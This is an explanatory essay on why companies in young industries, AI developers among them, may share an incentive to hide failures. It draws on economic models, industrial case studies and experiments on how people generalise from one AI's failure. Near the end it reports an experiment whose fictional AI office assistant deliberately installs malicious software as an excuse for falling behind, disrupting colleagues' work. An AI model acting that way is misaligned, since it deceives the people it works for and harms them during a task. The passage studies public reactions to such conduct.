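# Why young industries hide failures, and whether AI developers do

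## What is a shared incentive to hide failures?

Companies in an industry share an incentive to hide failures when news of one company's failure would hurt them all. Companies in young industries are especially likely to have this incentive, because outsiders know little about a new technology and often judge every company that uses it by the failures of one.

Suppose five companies make robots that lift frail people out of bed. One night a robot grips a sleeping patient too hard, and its motor cuts out a second before the grip would have broken a rib. Only the manufacturer's engineers, who read the logs the next morning, know what nearly happened. If the manufacturer publishes the logs, it will lose customers. Some will buy from the other four companies, but many hospitals may stop using lifting robots altogether, and a legislator may propose a ban. So the other four companies would also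 prefer that the logs stay private, even though they did nothing wrong.

The logs are failure information, meaning what a company knows about an accident, near miss, harmful result or dangerous behaviour of its product. The event was a near miss because it could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are easy to hide because they leave no injured person to complain, and many statistics also leave them out. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and screened news reports to keep only events in which harm had occurred, which would have excluded the robot's grip. There is also no agreed vocabulary for near misses in AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests developing standard ways to describe and classify incidents and near misses.

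### Private and shared incentives

The robot's manufacturer has a private incentive to hide the failure, which comes from the consequences of disclosure that only it would face. Lawsuits are a large part of these. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, and hoped that companies would contribute to it. Eight years later, few do. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this is because a plaintiff must establish a harm to sue for damages, and a company that writes an honest account of a harm may have to hand it over in court. This incentive would exist even if the company had no competitors.

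Whether companies share an incentive to hide failures depends on spillover, the loss or gain that one company's failure brings to the others. Rivals gain when the failing company's customers switch to them, but every company loses when customers give up on the technology. If the gains are larger, rivals benefit when the failure is published, so there is no shared incentive to hide it, no matter how much the failing company wants to.

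It is easy to mistake similar private incentives for a shared one. A hundred companies that each fear their own lawsuits will all keep quiet, and none of them need care what happens to the other ninety-nine. (The two can blur. McGregor notes that when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial in March 2026, roughly two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the result as a precedent. One company's defeat in court can then become a problem for its competitors.)

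A company that has just had a failure bears part of the common loss, because a ban on lifting robots would cover its own robots too. It therefore has a reason to hide the failure even if it is purely selfish and doesn't care about its rivals' losses. Its rivals would otherwise be the first to spread the news, but the threat of a ban gives them a reason to say nothing or to press for silence. Some of the company's staff may also keep quiet because they sincerely believe that the technology will save lives. Whether these reasons make hiding worthwhile depends on how likely the company is to get caught and how much it would lose if it were.

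### Why outsiders judge companies together

Spillover losses usually occur through collective reputation, the standing that companies share because outsiders cannot or do not tell them apart. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) traces it to partial information. Outsiders who know only some of what a member of a group has done also judge that member by what they know about the group. They would have no use for the group's reputation if they could see everything each member had done, and no member would have a reason to protect it if outsiders could see nothing.

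In Tirole's model, the damage from cheating can be permanent. Buyers have only some chance of discovering that a supplier has cheated before. If a temporary temptation leads every supplier to cheat once, their spoiled records give them less reason to be honest afterwards. New suppliers have clean records, but buyers cannot be sure of that and distrust them too, so honesty earns the newcomers little and they also cheat. If the old suppliers leave slowly enough, the group never recovers. A one-off crackdown on cheating has no comparable lasting effect in the model, though Tirole offers this as an example and not as a general result.

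The spiral does not carry over directly to industries with dangerous products, because an accident is not a choice to cheat. The point about information still applies, though. Anything that helps outsiders tell a careful company from a careless one weakens the shared incentive to hide failures. When all companies keep their failure records private, outsiders have more trouble telling them apart, so each company is more vulnerable to another's accident.

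Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, explain why this happens to companies in particular. Companies in one industry use similar technologies and practices, outsiders lack the expertise to compare them or find it too expensive to acquire, and dramatic events dominate people's impression of a group. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, an index of the whole energy industry's reputation fell by 25 percent. Better conduct gives a company limited protection. Nike, Gap and Starbucks all suffered from campaigns against their industries despite offering better working conditions than their peers. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study based on the European chlorine industry, treats industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, whose level depends on the worst contributor.

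Companies that share a reputation can also protect it by failing less often, instead of hiding their failures. Yue and Ingram's main example is the New York Clearing House Association, a club of banks that regulated its members before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914. Depositors who heard that one bank was in trouble would run on the others. This gave the banks a shared incentive to tell each other more, so the club made its members report their condition every week and could audit their books at any time. Yue and Ingram cite an estimate that membership cut a bank's chance of failing by 56 percent. But they also point out that companies can improve their reputation without fixing anything, which they can't do with a fishery or a polluted river.

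### Why new technologies are more exposed

A new industry also has to protect its legitimacy, which is public and official acceptance that the technology should exist and grow. *Fools Rush in?* (Aldrich and Fiol, 2007) divides legitimacy into a cognitive part (how far people take the new thing for granted) and a sociopolitical part (how far it fits accepted rules and standards). An established industry usually has both, which is why people don't propose abolishing lifts when one gets stuck.

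A single failure can hurt every company in a young industry, partly because the public has so little data. A failure after two hundred uses may be most of what people know about the technology, whereas after ten million uses it would hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. Customers also know few brands, so they have little basis for blaming one company rather than the technology. And governments are still writing the rules, so a badly timed accident can shape a law that binds the whole industry for decades.

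Customers can still tell companies in a new industry apart in some respects. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that ordinary users can compare AI products fairly well because reviewers and public tests document everyday errors. Business customers find it harder to judge a complex system in advance. Comparing products by their risk of a rare catastrophe is harder still, and Trout expects an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry's reputation. (Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance, so the conclusion suits Trout's interests, but the distinction between everyday and rare failures seems right.) The shared incentive to hide failures is therefore probably weak for a chatbot's arithmetic mistakes and strong for a dangerous act that people could imagine any company's model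 repeating.

### Forms of silence and audiences for disclosure

Silence can take three forms. In lone concealment, one company hides its own failure. In parallel silence, several companies know of similar failures and each keeps quiet without any agreement between them. In coordinated silence, they agree to keep quiet or press one another to do so. A company also chooses whom to tell. The four audiences that matter are the regulator, other companies, the people the failure affects, and the general public.

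Dow Chemical warned a competitor, but not the public, about the danger of vinyl chloride, the gas from which manufacturers make PVC plastic. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride*, recount that industry experiments in 1959 found liver damage in rabbits that had repeatedly breathed the gas at 200 parts per million, when the limit for workers was 500. A Dow toxicologist wrote to a counterpart at the competitor, B.F. Goodrich, predicting "rather appreciable injury" at the permitted level. The toxicologist asked Goodrich to keep this opinion confidential but to use it as it saw fit in its own plants.

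In late 1972 manufacturers learned that the researcher Cesare Maltoni had found liver and kidney cancers in rodents exposed to 250 parts per million of vinyl chloride. Eight months later industry representatives met government officials and did not mention his findings. The public found out in early 1974, when newspapers reported that three workers at a Goodrich plant in Kentucky had died. They had the same rare liver cancer as Maltoni's animals.

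This account comes from a commentary whose lead author worked for an environmental group. The chemical industry's trade association objected strongly to it, but the objections in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research* (Price, 2005) mainly concern a later government review of the cancer evidence, not the letter or the meeting. A more serious limitation is that the case illustrates how companies keep silent but is not evidence that new industries do so more, because PVC was already an established business.

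Parallel and coordinated silence look the same from outside, and usually only documents or witnesses can show which one occurred. After the Three Mile Island accident, for example, the plant's operator sued the reactor's manufacturer for $4 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reported that they settled for rebates of up to $37 million on later purchases, under one percent of the claim. According to Trout, the trial had begun to expose damaging facts about both companies, and other nuclear plant owners pressed them to settle. That would be coordinated silence with a shared motive. But Trout relies on a single newspaper opinion piece from the time, and a weak legal case could also explain the small settlement.

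The same industry later protected its common interest by exposing a careless member. Trout reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the plant owners had set up to inspect one another, leaked damaging information about one owner to the federal regulator and so got that owner's two top executives removed.

What AI companies must disclose also depends on the audience. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American securities law requires public filings about risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 AI incidents against such filings and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. A reader would therefore learn little about AI failures from these filings. But the figure doesn't measure concealment, because every incident was already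 in a public database, and many of the companies used AI but did not develop it.

### What silence costs

When a company hides a failure, others are likely to repeat it. McGregor describes product teams that start from zero because nobody has given them a record of what went wrong elsewhere. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same gap from an insurer's point of view, noting that AI developers have detailed logs only of their own systems' failures, and that outside researchers who study the whole industry have only public information.

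The other harm falls on people who are exposed to risks they haven't been told about, and confidential sharing between companies does not remove it. Dow's letter gave Goodrich a chance to make its plants safer, but Goodrich's workers still could not ask for protection or choose to leave. Companies can also greatly overestimate the losses that disclosure will bring. Once the deaths became public, the American workplace regulator cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1. Industry spokespeople predicted plant closures and lost jobs, but Sass and colleagues report that virtually every American plant met the new limit within two years, while sales kept growing quickly.

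### Signs of a shared motive

A company that fears a lawsuit may behave the same way as one that fears for its whole field. Three signs can help tell them apart in industries such as self-driving cars, gene therapy, commercial spaceflight and AI.

The most direct sign of a shared incentive is that people inside a company cited harm to the whole field as a reason for keeping quiet. Such statements usually come out only through a lawsuit, a leak or an investigation. They also deserve some suspicion, since an executive who is protecting the share price may claim to be protecting the technology because it sounds better.

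Another sign is that other companies knew of the failure and kept silent. Competitors normally have good reason to publicise a rival's failure, so their silence suggests that they expected to lose from publication too. But they may have kept silent because they had promised confidentiality or had a similar failure of their own. The 1959 letter shows this sign but not the more direct one, because Dow's toxicologist wrote only that the opinion was not yet ready to circulate and did not mention any danger to the industry.

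The third sign is that companies worked together to keep reporting duties weak, for instance by lobbying for a narrow definition of a reportable accident. Such efforts often leave a public record, which makes this sign the easiest of the three to find and to overinterpret. Companies may also oppose reporting because it takes staff time and can reveal details that help competitors or attackers. Opposition is the strongest evidence of a shared incentive when the proposed report would take little time to write and would not identify the company, because a company worried only about its own reputation would have little reason to oppose it.

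## When does hiding a failure pay?

A company gains by hiding a failure if the failure is unlikely enough to come out. How unlikely it has to be depends on what disclosure would cost, what a failed cover-up would cost, and how much of each loss falls on other companies. A small model with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see.

### Four companies and one failure

Suppose four equally large companies make lifting robots, and one has just had the near miss with the gripping motor. If it publishes the logs, it loses L = 10 and each of its three rivals loses s = 4, because some hospitals give up on lifting robots. If it hides the logs, they come out anyway with probability q. If they do, the company loses L + K = 25, where K = 15 is the cover-up penalty, the extra loss for hiding the failure. Each rival loses s' = 6.

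| What happens | Failing company loses | Each rival loses | All four lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company discloses | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| It hides the failure, which comes out | 25 | 6 | 43 |
| It hides the failure, which stays secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company compares a certain loss of 10 with an expected loss of 25q, so it hides the failure if q is below 0.40. An owner of all four companies would compare 22 with 43q and hide the failure if q is below 22/43, or about 0.51.

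When the chance of a failure coming out is between 0.40 and 0.51, the industry as a whole benefits from silence, but the company on its own would disclose. The shared incentive could change what happens only in this range. Below 0.40, the company's private incentive is enough, so the industry's interests aren't needed to explain why a company concealed something that had a one in ten chance of coming out.

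Now suppose a cover-up makes the public distrust every maker of lifting robots, so that s' is 12 instead of 6. A failed cover-up then costs the four companies 25 + 36 = 61, and the industry's threshold falls to 22/61, about 0.36, while the company's own threshold stays at 0.40. If q is 0.38, the company hides the failure, even though the four companies together would do better on average if it disclosed it.

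The general condition is short. The company prefers silence if q is below L/(L + K), and its rivals prefer it if q is below s/s'. The industry's threshold is (L + 3s)/(L + K + 3s'), which always lies between those two values. So the shared incentive favours silence only if

s/s' > L/(L + K).

With s' at 6, the left side is 0.67 and the right side is 0.40, so the rivals want more silence than the company does. With s' at 12, the left side is 0.33 and they want less. A failed cover-up multiplies the company's own loss by 2.5, and rivals want more silence than the company only if it multiplies theirs by less than that. The number of rivals affects how far the industry's threshold is from the company's, but not whether it is higher or lower. With s' at 6 and nineteen rivals instead of three, each losing the same amounts as before, the industry's threshold would be 0.62 rather than 0.51.

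An industry can therefore be better off with an honest report even if it hurts every company, because the scandal that might follow a cover-up would be much worse. How much worse depends largely on whom the public blames. s' stays close to s if people think the company that lied is an exception, but it can be several times larger if they conclude that all the others are probably lying too.

Delay makes hiding more attractive, because a hidden failure may come out years later, after the managers who hid it have left. If managers count a distant loss at four-fifths of its size, the company's threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The industry's threshold rises in the same proportion, so the condition above does not change. The model includes injuries to patients only when they lead to lawsuits or lost sales.

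### Rivals who gain from disclosure

Rivals can also gain from a disclosure, which makes s negative. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's slides on voluntary disclosure, separates news about one company from news about something all companies share. A company's announcement that it has cut its production costs is bad for competitors, while an announcement of strong demand for a common product is good for them. News of a failure has the opposite effects. If the robot gripped too hard because its factory skipped an inspection, rivals can gain because hospitals can buy from them instead. If it gripped too hard because nobody yet knows how to sense a fragile rib, the news hurts rivals too, since their robots have the same problem.

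Suppose each rival gains 2 in new customers when the company discloses, but still loses 6 in a scandal. The industry then loses only 10 − 6 = 4 from disclosure, so it prefers silence only if q is below 4/43, about 0.09. The company's own threshold is still 0.40, but its rivals would willingly publish the logs themselves.

Rivals may also learn from the logs how to fix the same fault in their own robots, in which case the value of that lesson is subtracted from s. In the original example, a lesson worth more than 1.6 to each rival makes the shared incentive favour openness, and a lesson worth 3 lowers the industry's threshold to 0.30. The rivals would do better still if the company told only them, as Dow told Goodrich in 1959, because they would get the lesson without the public alarm.

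Each company's reports also help investors value its peers, which is one of the main reasons for regulating disclosure, according to *Intertemporal Variation in the Externalities of Peer-Firm Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). The reporting company isn't paid for that benefit, so it is likely to report too little.

Bad news about a technology may even suit an established company if it scares off newcomers. Smith notes that good news about a whole market tends to attract new competitors, which gives existing companies a reason to hide it. By the same logic, a company with a secure position might not mind an accident report that makes it harder for start-ups to raise money.

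### Why a shared interest may change nothing

Suppose q is 0.45, with s' back at 6. Hiding the failure would cost the company 11.25 on average and disclosing it costs 10, so the company discloses. Each rival then loses 4, compared with an average of 2.7 if the company had hidden the failure. Disclosure leaves the three rivals 3.9 worse off in total, so they would have been better off paying the company the 1.25 it needed to keep quiet. But each would rather the other two paid, and a payment for silence would look terrible if it became public.

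This is a free-rider problem because every company benefits from the technology's good reputation but would rather leave others to protect it. A company acting alone ignores its rivals' losses, so a shared interest won't change its behaviour unless something makes it bear those losses itself.

A company can have a reason to hide a failure, even when silence leaves it worse off, if the others will then hide theirs later. When q is 0.45, the failing company loses 1.25 by staying silent, and each of the others avoids a loss of 1.3. If all four companies fail equally often, then over four failures each loses 1.25 once and avoids a loss of 1.3 three times, which leaves it 2.65 better off.

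Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examine a similar problem. The three authors, all then at OpenAI, ask when competing AI companies would keep up their spending on safety, not when they would keep quiet. They assume that a company cooperates if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Here p is the probability that the other company cooperates. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. Cooperation is easier when the companies trust each other (high p), when they gain a lot by cooperating and lose a lot by failing to, and when neither can gain much by not cooperating when the other does. Meeting repeatedly also helps, because they can then build trust and punish a breach.

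All of this would help companies keep quiet together just as well as it would help them keep a safety promise. A pact of silence is in one way easier to police, because rivals would see a published failure but might not notice a company secretly skimping on safety. However, companies can reward a rival's silence only if they know about the failure it is hiding, and every company that learns of a failure could leak it. Askell and colleagues add that AI development may resemble a one-off game if a sudden advance could put one company far ahead. A company that expects to make such an advance has little reason to care whether its rivals will cooperate later.

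A trade body can also make a company take its rivals' losses into account. Tirole gives the example of a car buyer who doesn't know which workers built the car. The workers still have a reason to build it well, because their employer knows more than the buyer and can fire them. A trade body that knows its members' records could discipline them in the same way. It might punish a member for hiding a failure or for publishing one, depending on which side of the threshold the industry is on.

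Such bodies also differ in how much power they have. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations above Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear regulator can monitor the institute's programme and impose real penalties.

A common supplier has a more direct interest. If one firm makes the gripping motors for all four companies, it loses orders from all of them when hospitals give up on lifting robots, and it may put pressure on any customer that is about to publish a failure. A very large company needs no outside pressure to hide one. If the failing company owned two of the four makers, its threshold would be 14/31, or about 0.45, and if it owned three, about 0.49. A start-up with a tiny share of the market has almost no stake in other companies' losses.

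### Silence as bad news

In the model, a company loses nothing by staying silent about a failure unless the failure comes out. Two economists challenged that assumption in 1981, arguing that sensible customers treat silence as bad news.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing must have none. So every seller with any apples does best to state the true number.

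When the companies with the best records publish them, customers think less of the companies that stay silent. The best of those then gain by publishing too, and so on until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. Because the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", the salesman discloses everything.

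Even partial suspicion would make hiding less profitable in the four-company model. Suppose a silent company loses 4 in sales because hospitals suspect it of hiding something, even if the failure never comes out. It then hides the failure only if 25q + 4(1 − q) is below 10, so the threshold for q falls from 0.40 to about 0.29. If suspicion alone costs the company 10, as much as disclosure would, hiding never pays.

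Safety records are harder to check than apples, though. Unravelling begins when good companies prove that they are good, and while a company can easily prove that a failure happened, it can hardly prove that it has had no near misses. Grossman's partial answer is that when buyers cannot verify a product's quality, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which buyers can see. A robot maker could promise to compensate every injured patient, and hospitals would have doubts about a maker that refused. But a near miss injures nobody, so this kind of warranty would not reveal it.

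The bigger gap is that both arguments assume customers know the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledges this, noting that the buyer can in effect check a claim like "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In Smith's account of the argument, some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can pretend to have none.

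Suppose hospitals would pay 100 for a robot that has passed a long safety trial and 60 for one that has failed it. Half of all robots would pass, so an untested robot is worth 80. Of eight makers, four have run no trial, two have passed and two have failed. The two that passed publish their results. Hospitals can't tell the other six apart, so they pay each the average value of the six robots, about 73. A maker that failed therefore gets 13 more by keeping quiet than by publishing. If nine in ten makers had run the trial, a maker that failed would gain less than 4 by keeping quiet, and if hospitals knew that every maker had run the trial, it would gain nothing.

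The worst results are the most likely to stay hidden. In Smith's version of the model, if quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all companies have nothing to report, companies with results below about 41 keep quiet, while those with milder bad news publish it. If only one company in ten has nothing to report, the cut-off falls to about 24.

Near misses fit Dye's account well, since outsiders usually don't know that one has occurred. After a crash on a public road, everyone knows that the company has data about it, so refusing to release the data looks suspicious. The company may still refuse. Smith also covers models in which disclosure has a fixed cost, and in these some companies keep quiet even though everyone knows they have news. On the same scale from 0 to 100, a cost of 10 keeps every company below 20 quiet. The lawsuits that McGregor thinks deter companies from contributing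 to the AI Incident Database could be such a cost.

Some evidence suggests that unravelling occurs when outsiders know what to ask for. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) studies American streetcar companies in the 1890s, when a new quarterly newspaper supplement gave them a place to publish their earnings. A quarter of the companies withheld their figures from the first issue. Almost all of these began to publish within the next couple of issues, starting with the relatively better ones. But investors knew that every streetcar company had earnings, while outsiders can't assume that a company has had a near miss.

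One company's disclosure can also make it harder for the others to plead ignorance. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, and how other waste management firms did the same after Chambers Development wrote off costs from its waste disposal business. A robot maker that publishes a failure of its robot's grip could likewise prompt hospitals to ask the other three makers whether they have had one. Any that have would stand to lose more from the disclosure than the model's 4, which gives them another reason to want silence.

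Companies may hide less than these theories predict. Smith cites research finding that managers forecast bad earnings more often than such models can explain. The managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue them for disclosing bad news too late.

### Can a shared reputation improve quality?

Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017) show in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* that a shared reputation can sometimes make companies invest more in quality, even though it seems likely to make them careless, because each can rely on the others' good work. As a possible example of carelessness, they mention a claim that Washington State's apples declined in the 1990s partly because so many growers shared the state's name.

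The model has two firms, each either competent or incompetent. Only a competent firm can invest to make a good product more likely. Customers see whether the last two products were good but not whether the firm invested. If each firm has its own brand, customers see each firm's record. Under a collective brand, they see one record and cannot tell which firm made which product.

When only a competent firm can make a product well, a firm with its own brand proves its competence with one good product. A second adds nothing to its reputation in the short run, so the firm is tempted to stop investing and rely on its existing reputation. When two firms share a collective brand, one good product shows only that at least one of them is competent, so both still have a reason to invest. If half of all firms are competent and their investments almost always succeed, a second good product raises the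 estimated chance that a given firm is competent to 83 percent, while a bad one leaves it at 50 percent.

The drawback is that each firm can also count on the other to repair the brand later. Neeman and colleagues find that the collective brand generally gives the stronger incentive when firms are impatient, meaning they care much more about the next sale than about later ones. When investment almost always succeeds, the collective brand gives the stronger incentive even to patient firms. In that case, it also works better when customers start out thinking that most firms are competent.

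That last result reverses when good firms never fail if they invest, so that a single bad product exposes a firm as incompetent. The collective brand then helps when customers start out sceptical. A firm with its own brand has so little reputation left after a failure that investing further hardly seems worthwhile. Under a collective brand, customers don't know which firm was to blame, so both firms can still win back some trust. This case is probably closer to a young and dangerous technology, where a wary public may take any accident as proof of carelessness.

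In this model, though, customers see every recent product, including the bad ones. A firm that could hide its bad products would have much less reason to pay for good ones, whether or not it shared its name with anyone.

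## Does one company's failure hurt the others?

Studies of the American chemical, toy and car industries have found that one company's failure hurt others with similar products. The damage ranged from a fraction of a percent of a rival's share price to about a third of its annual sales. Experiments suggest that people also generalise readily from one AI system to the rest, but there is less experimental evidence about how people judge AI companies.

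### Chemical accidents and Responsible Care

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how accidents at chemical plants between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks, and kept the 92 that had injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other major news about the company. For each of 735 companies with chemical operations in the United States, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market, then added up the difference between actual and expected returns over the five days after an accident.

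An accident that injured an average number of workers, about 3.5, lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4 percent. Other companies with a plant in the same narrow branch of the industry lost about 0.15 percent. If a worker died, the responsible company lost a further 2.6 percent and the others a further 0.83 percent. If all the companies were the same size, ten other companies losing 0.15 percent each would together lose more than the company that had the accident.

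Chemical accidents hurt rival companies more after December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch about 0.3 percent of their share price. In the five years after, it cost them about 1.1 percent. Insurers also became reluctant to cover chemical operations, even ones that posed no danger to the public. Companies therefore had the strongest reason to want accidents kept quiet when the public was most worried.

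The industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Its first rules, which appeared in late 1989, required members to tell people living near their plants about the risks and to respond to residents' concerns. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association improved its emergency advice centre and spent millions on advertising. After the programme began, the spillover from an average accident to other companies became negligible, so rivals had little reason to want an accident hidden.

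Under the programme, accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry. This does not seem to be because members became cleaner, since earlier studies found that they cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Companies outside the programme benefited as much as members, so it was the kind of public good that free-riding usually undermines. Barnett and King think that openness explains the result. Someone who has toured a plant and knows what could go wrong learns less from an accident, so has less reason to worry about other plants.

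That would matter because it would mean companies can weaken the shared incentive to hide failures by being open before anything goes wrong. But Barnett and King did not measure how much companies told their neighbours, and advertising, lobbying or faster help in emergencies could have produced the same pattern. Memories of Bhopal were also fading. The time since the disaster did not explain the change when they tested it, but with one disaster, one programme and no comparison industry, they could not completely separate the programme's effect from the effect of time.

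A typical accident hurt companies that made similar chemicals, but there's no sign that it hurt chemical companies in general. Across all the other chemical companies, including those with no plant in the affected branch, the average return after an accident was 0.14 percent above what the market predicted.

Barnett and King left out fifteen accidents that injured nobody, because these hadn't affected even the responsible company's share price. Publishing a near miss may therefore have little effect on a chemical company's share price. The effect could be larger for a new technology. They quote research by Slovic and Weber suggesting that a train crash may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, whereas a small incident in a poorly understood technology can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

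### Recalled toys and cheating cars

Share prices reflect what investors expect, so researchers have also studied what customers buy. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied toy sales after the American product safety regulator issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007. Most of the recalls involved high levels of lead, and almost all of the recalled toys were made in China. Freedman and colleagues found that manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25 percent fewer infant and preschool toys that Christmas than in earlier years.

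Manufacturers that did have recalls lost sales of the types of toy involved, but sales of their other types did not fall disproportionately. Parents seem to have become wary of certain kinds of toy more than of certain companies. The 25 percent figure is less certain than the pattern, because it comes from a comparison with earlier years and a recession was beginning in late 2007. According to NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, the uproar also led to new safety rules in 2008, which applied to careful manufacturers too.

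The largest spillover followed the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared the change in other German carmakers' sales with the change at non-German carmakers, and modelled how buyers choose between cars. They estimated that the other German carmakers lost 34.6 percent of their annual sales and that buyers valued their cars $2,057 less on average. Internet searches and the tone of Twitter posts also suggested that the cause was damage to a shared reputation.

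The estimated loss of a third of annual sales because of another company's software is large, and it may be too high. If some buyers switched from German cars to Japanese or American ones, the scandal helped the companies in the comparison group, which would exaggerate the German makers' loss. The scandal was also unusually large and well publicized, so it is a poor guide to the effects of an ordinary recall.

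### When rivals gain

An earlier version of the study by Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the Volkswagen scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Most of the decline came from damage to their reputation, and some came from buyers moving away from diesel. Customers who left Volkswagen for these brands offset part of the loss. In other cases, rivals gain more than they lose.

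Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found gains of this kind among some competitors of bankrupt companies. On average, competitors' shares fell by about 1 percent after a bankruptcy announcement, and they fell further in industries where share prices normally moved together. But they rose in industries with a few large companies and little debt. Bankruptcies differ from safety failures, but investors can learn something about the whole industry from either, and both free customers to go elsewhere.

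One company's failure is more likely to hurt another when their products are similar, as the chemical and toy studies show. The apparent cause of the failure matters too. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes earlier research which found that a scandal spreads to other brands when the company, or the feature that caused the scandal, is typical of its category. For example, doubts about the meat in Burger King's hamburgers could hurt Wendy's, because both sell hamburgers.

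In a concentrated market, each rival picks up a larger share of the customers who leave the company that failed. Suppose the maker of a faulty lifting robot loses customers worth 9, who are split evenly among its competitors. Each competitor also loses 4 because other hospitals give up on lifting robots. With three competitors, each gains 3 and ends up only 1 worse off. With nineteen, each gains less than 0.5 and ends up more than 3.5 worse off.

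Companies in a concentrated industry don't always gain from a rival's failure, however. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the recalling company, even though it was an obvious alternative for customers. Investors may have expected General Motors cars to have similar faults, or expected stricter rules for all three companies.

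### Do people blame all AI for one system's failure?

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people to find out whether people generalise more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's. In a typical experiment, participants read a news story about a state government that had miscalculated disability benefits. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make the same kind of mistake in a different state.

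The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The difference was similar in a nationally representative sample (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78). In another experiment, people who scored well on a quiz about AI generalised as much as those who scored badly. Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are.

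If that explanation is right, telling people that algorithms differ should remove the effect. In one experiment, some participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common. This lowered the average rating of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 that participants gave a person. Having a person make the final decision with the algorithm's help also removed the difference. These results support Tirole's idea that a shared reputation depends on what outsiders can see. But telling people that two algorithms have almost nothing in common comes close to telling them not to generalise, and companies whose systems are similar couldn't honestly make that claim.

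Every group in the experiments read about a failure, so the results can't show how much the story itself lowered people's opinion of the second algorithm. Part of the difference might reflect what people already thought of algorithms. But a general dislike of algorithms would not explain why the difference disappeared when people learned that the systems varied.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include such a comparison. Some participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and the damage disrupted its colleagues' work. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and harmed nobody. Everyone then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to do various immoral things, again from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 720 participants.

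A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants only.

| Group that participants rated | Rating after a harmless act | Rating after a harmful act | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

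One assistant's misconduct made people think worse of similar assistants, whether the assistant was human or AI, and the size of the effect did not differ statistically significantly between the two. When participants judged humans or AIs in general, only the AI's misconduct had an effect, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. Participants may have known too much about humans for one story to change their minds. Even after reading about the harmful AI, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to behave immorally.

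Participants read a fictional scenario and answered right afterward, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last a month. Manoli and colleagues also excluded the roughly 18 percent of recruits who failed a question about whether the assistant was an AI or a human, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than most people who read the news.

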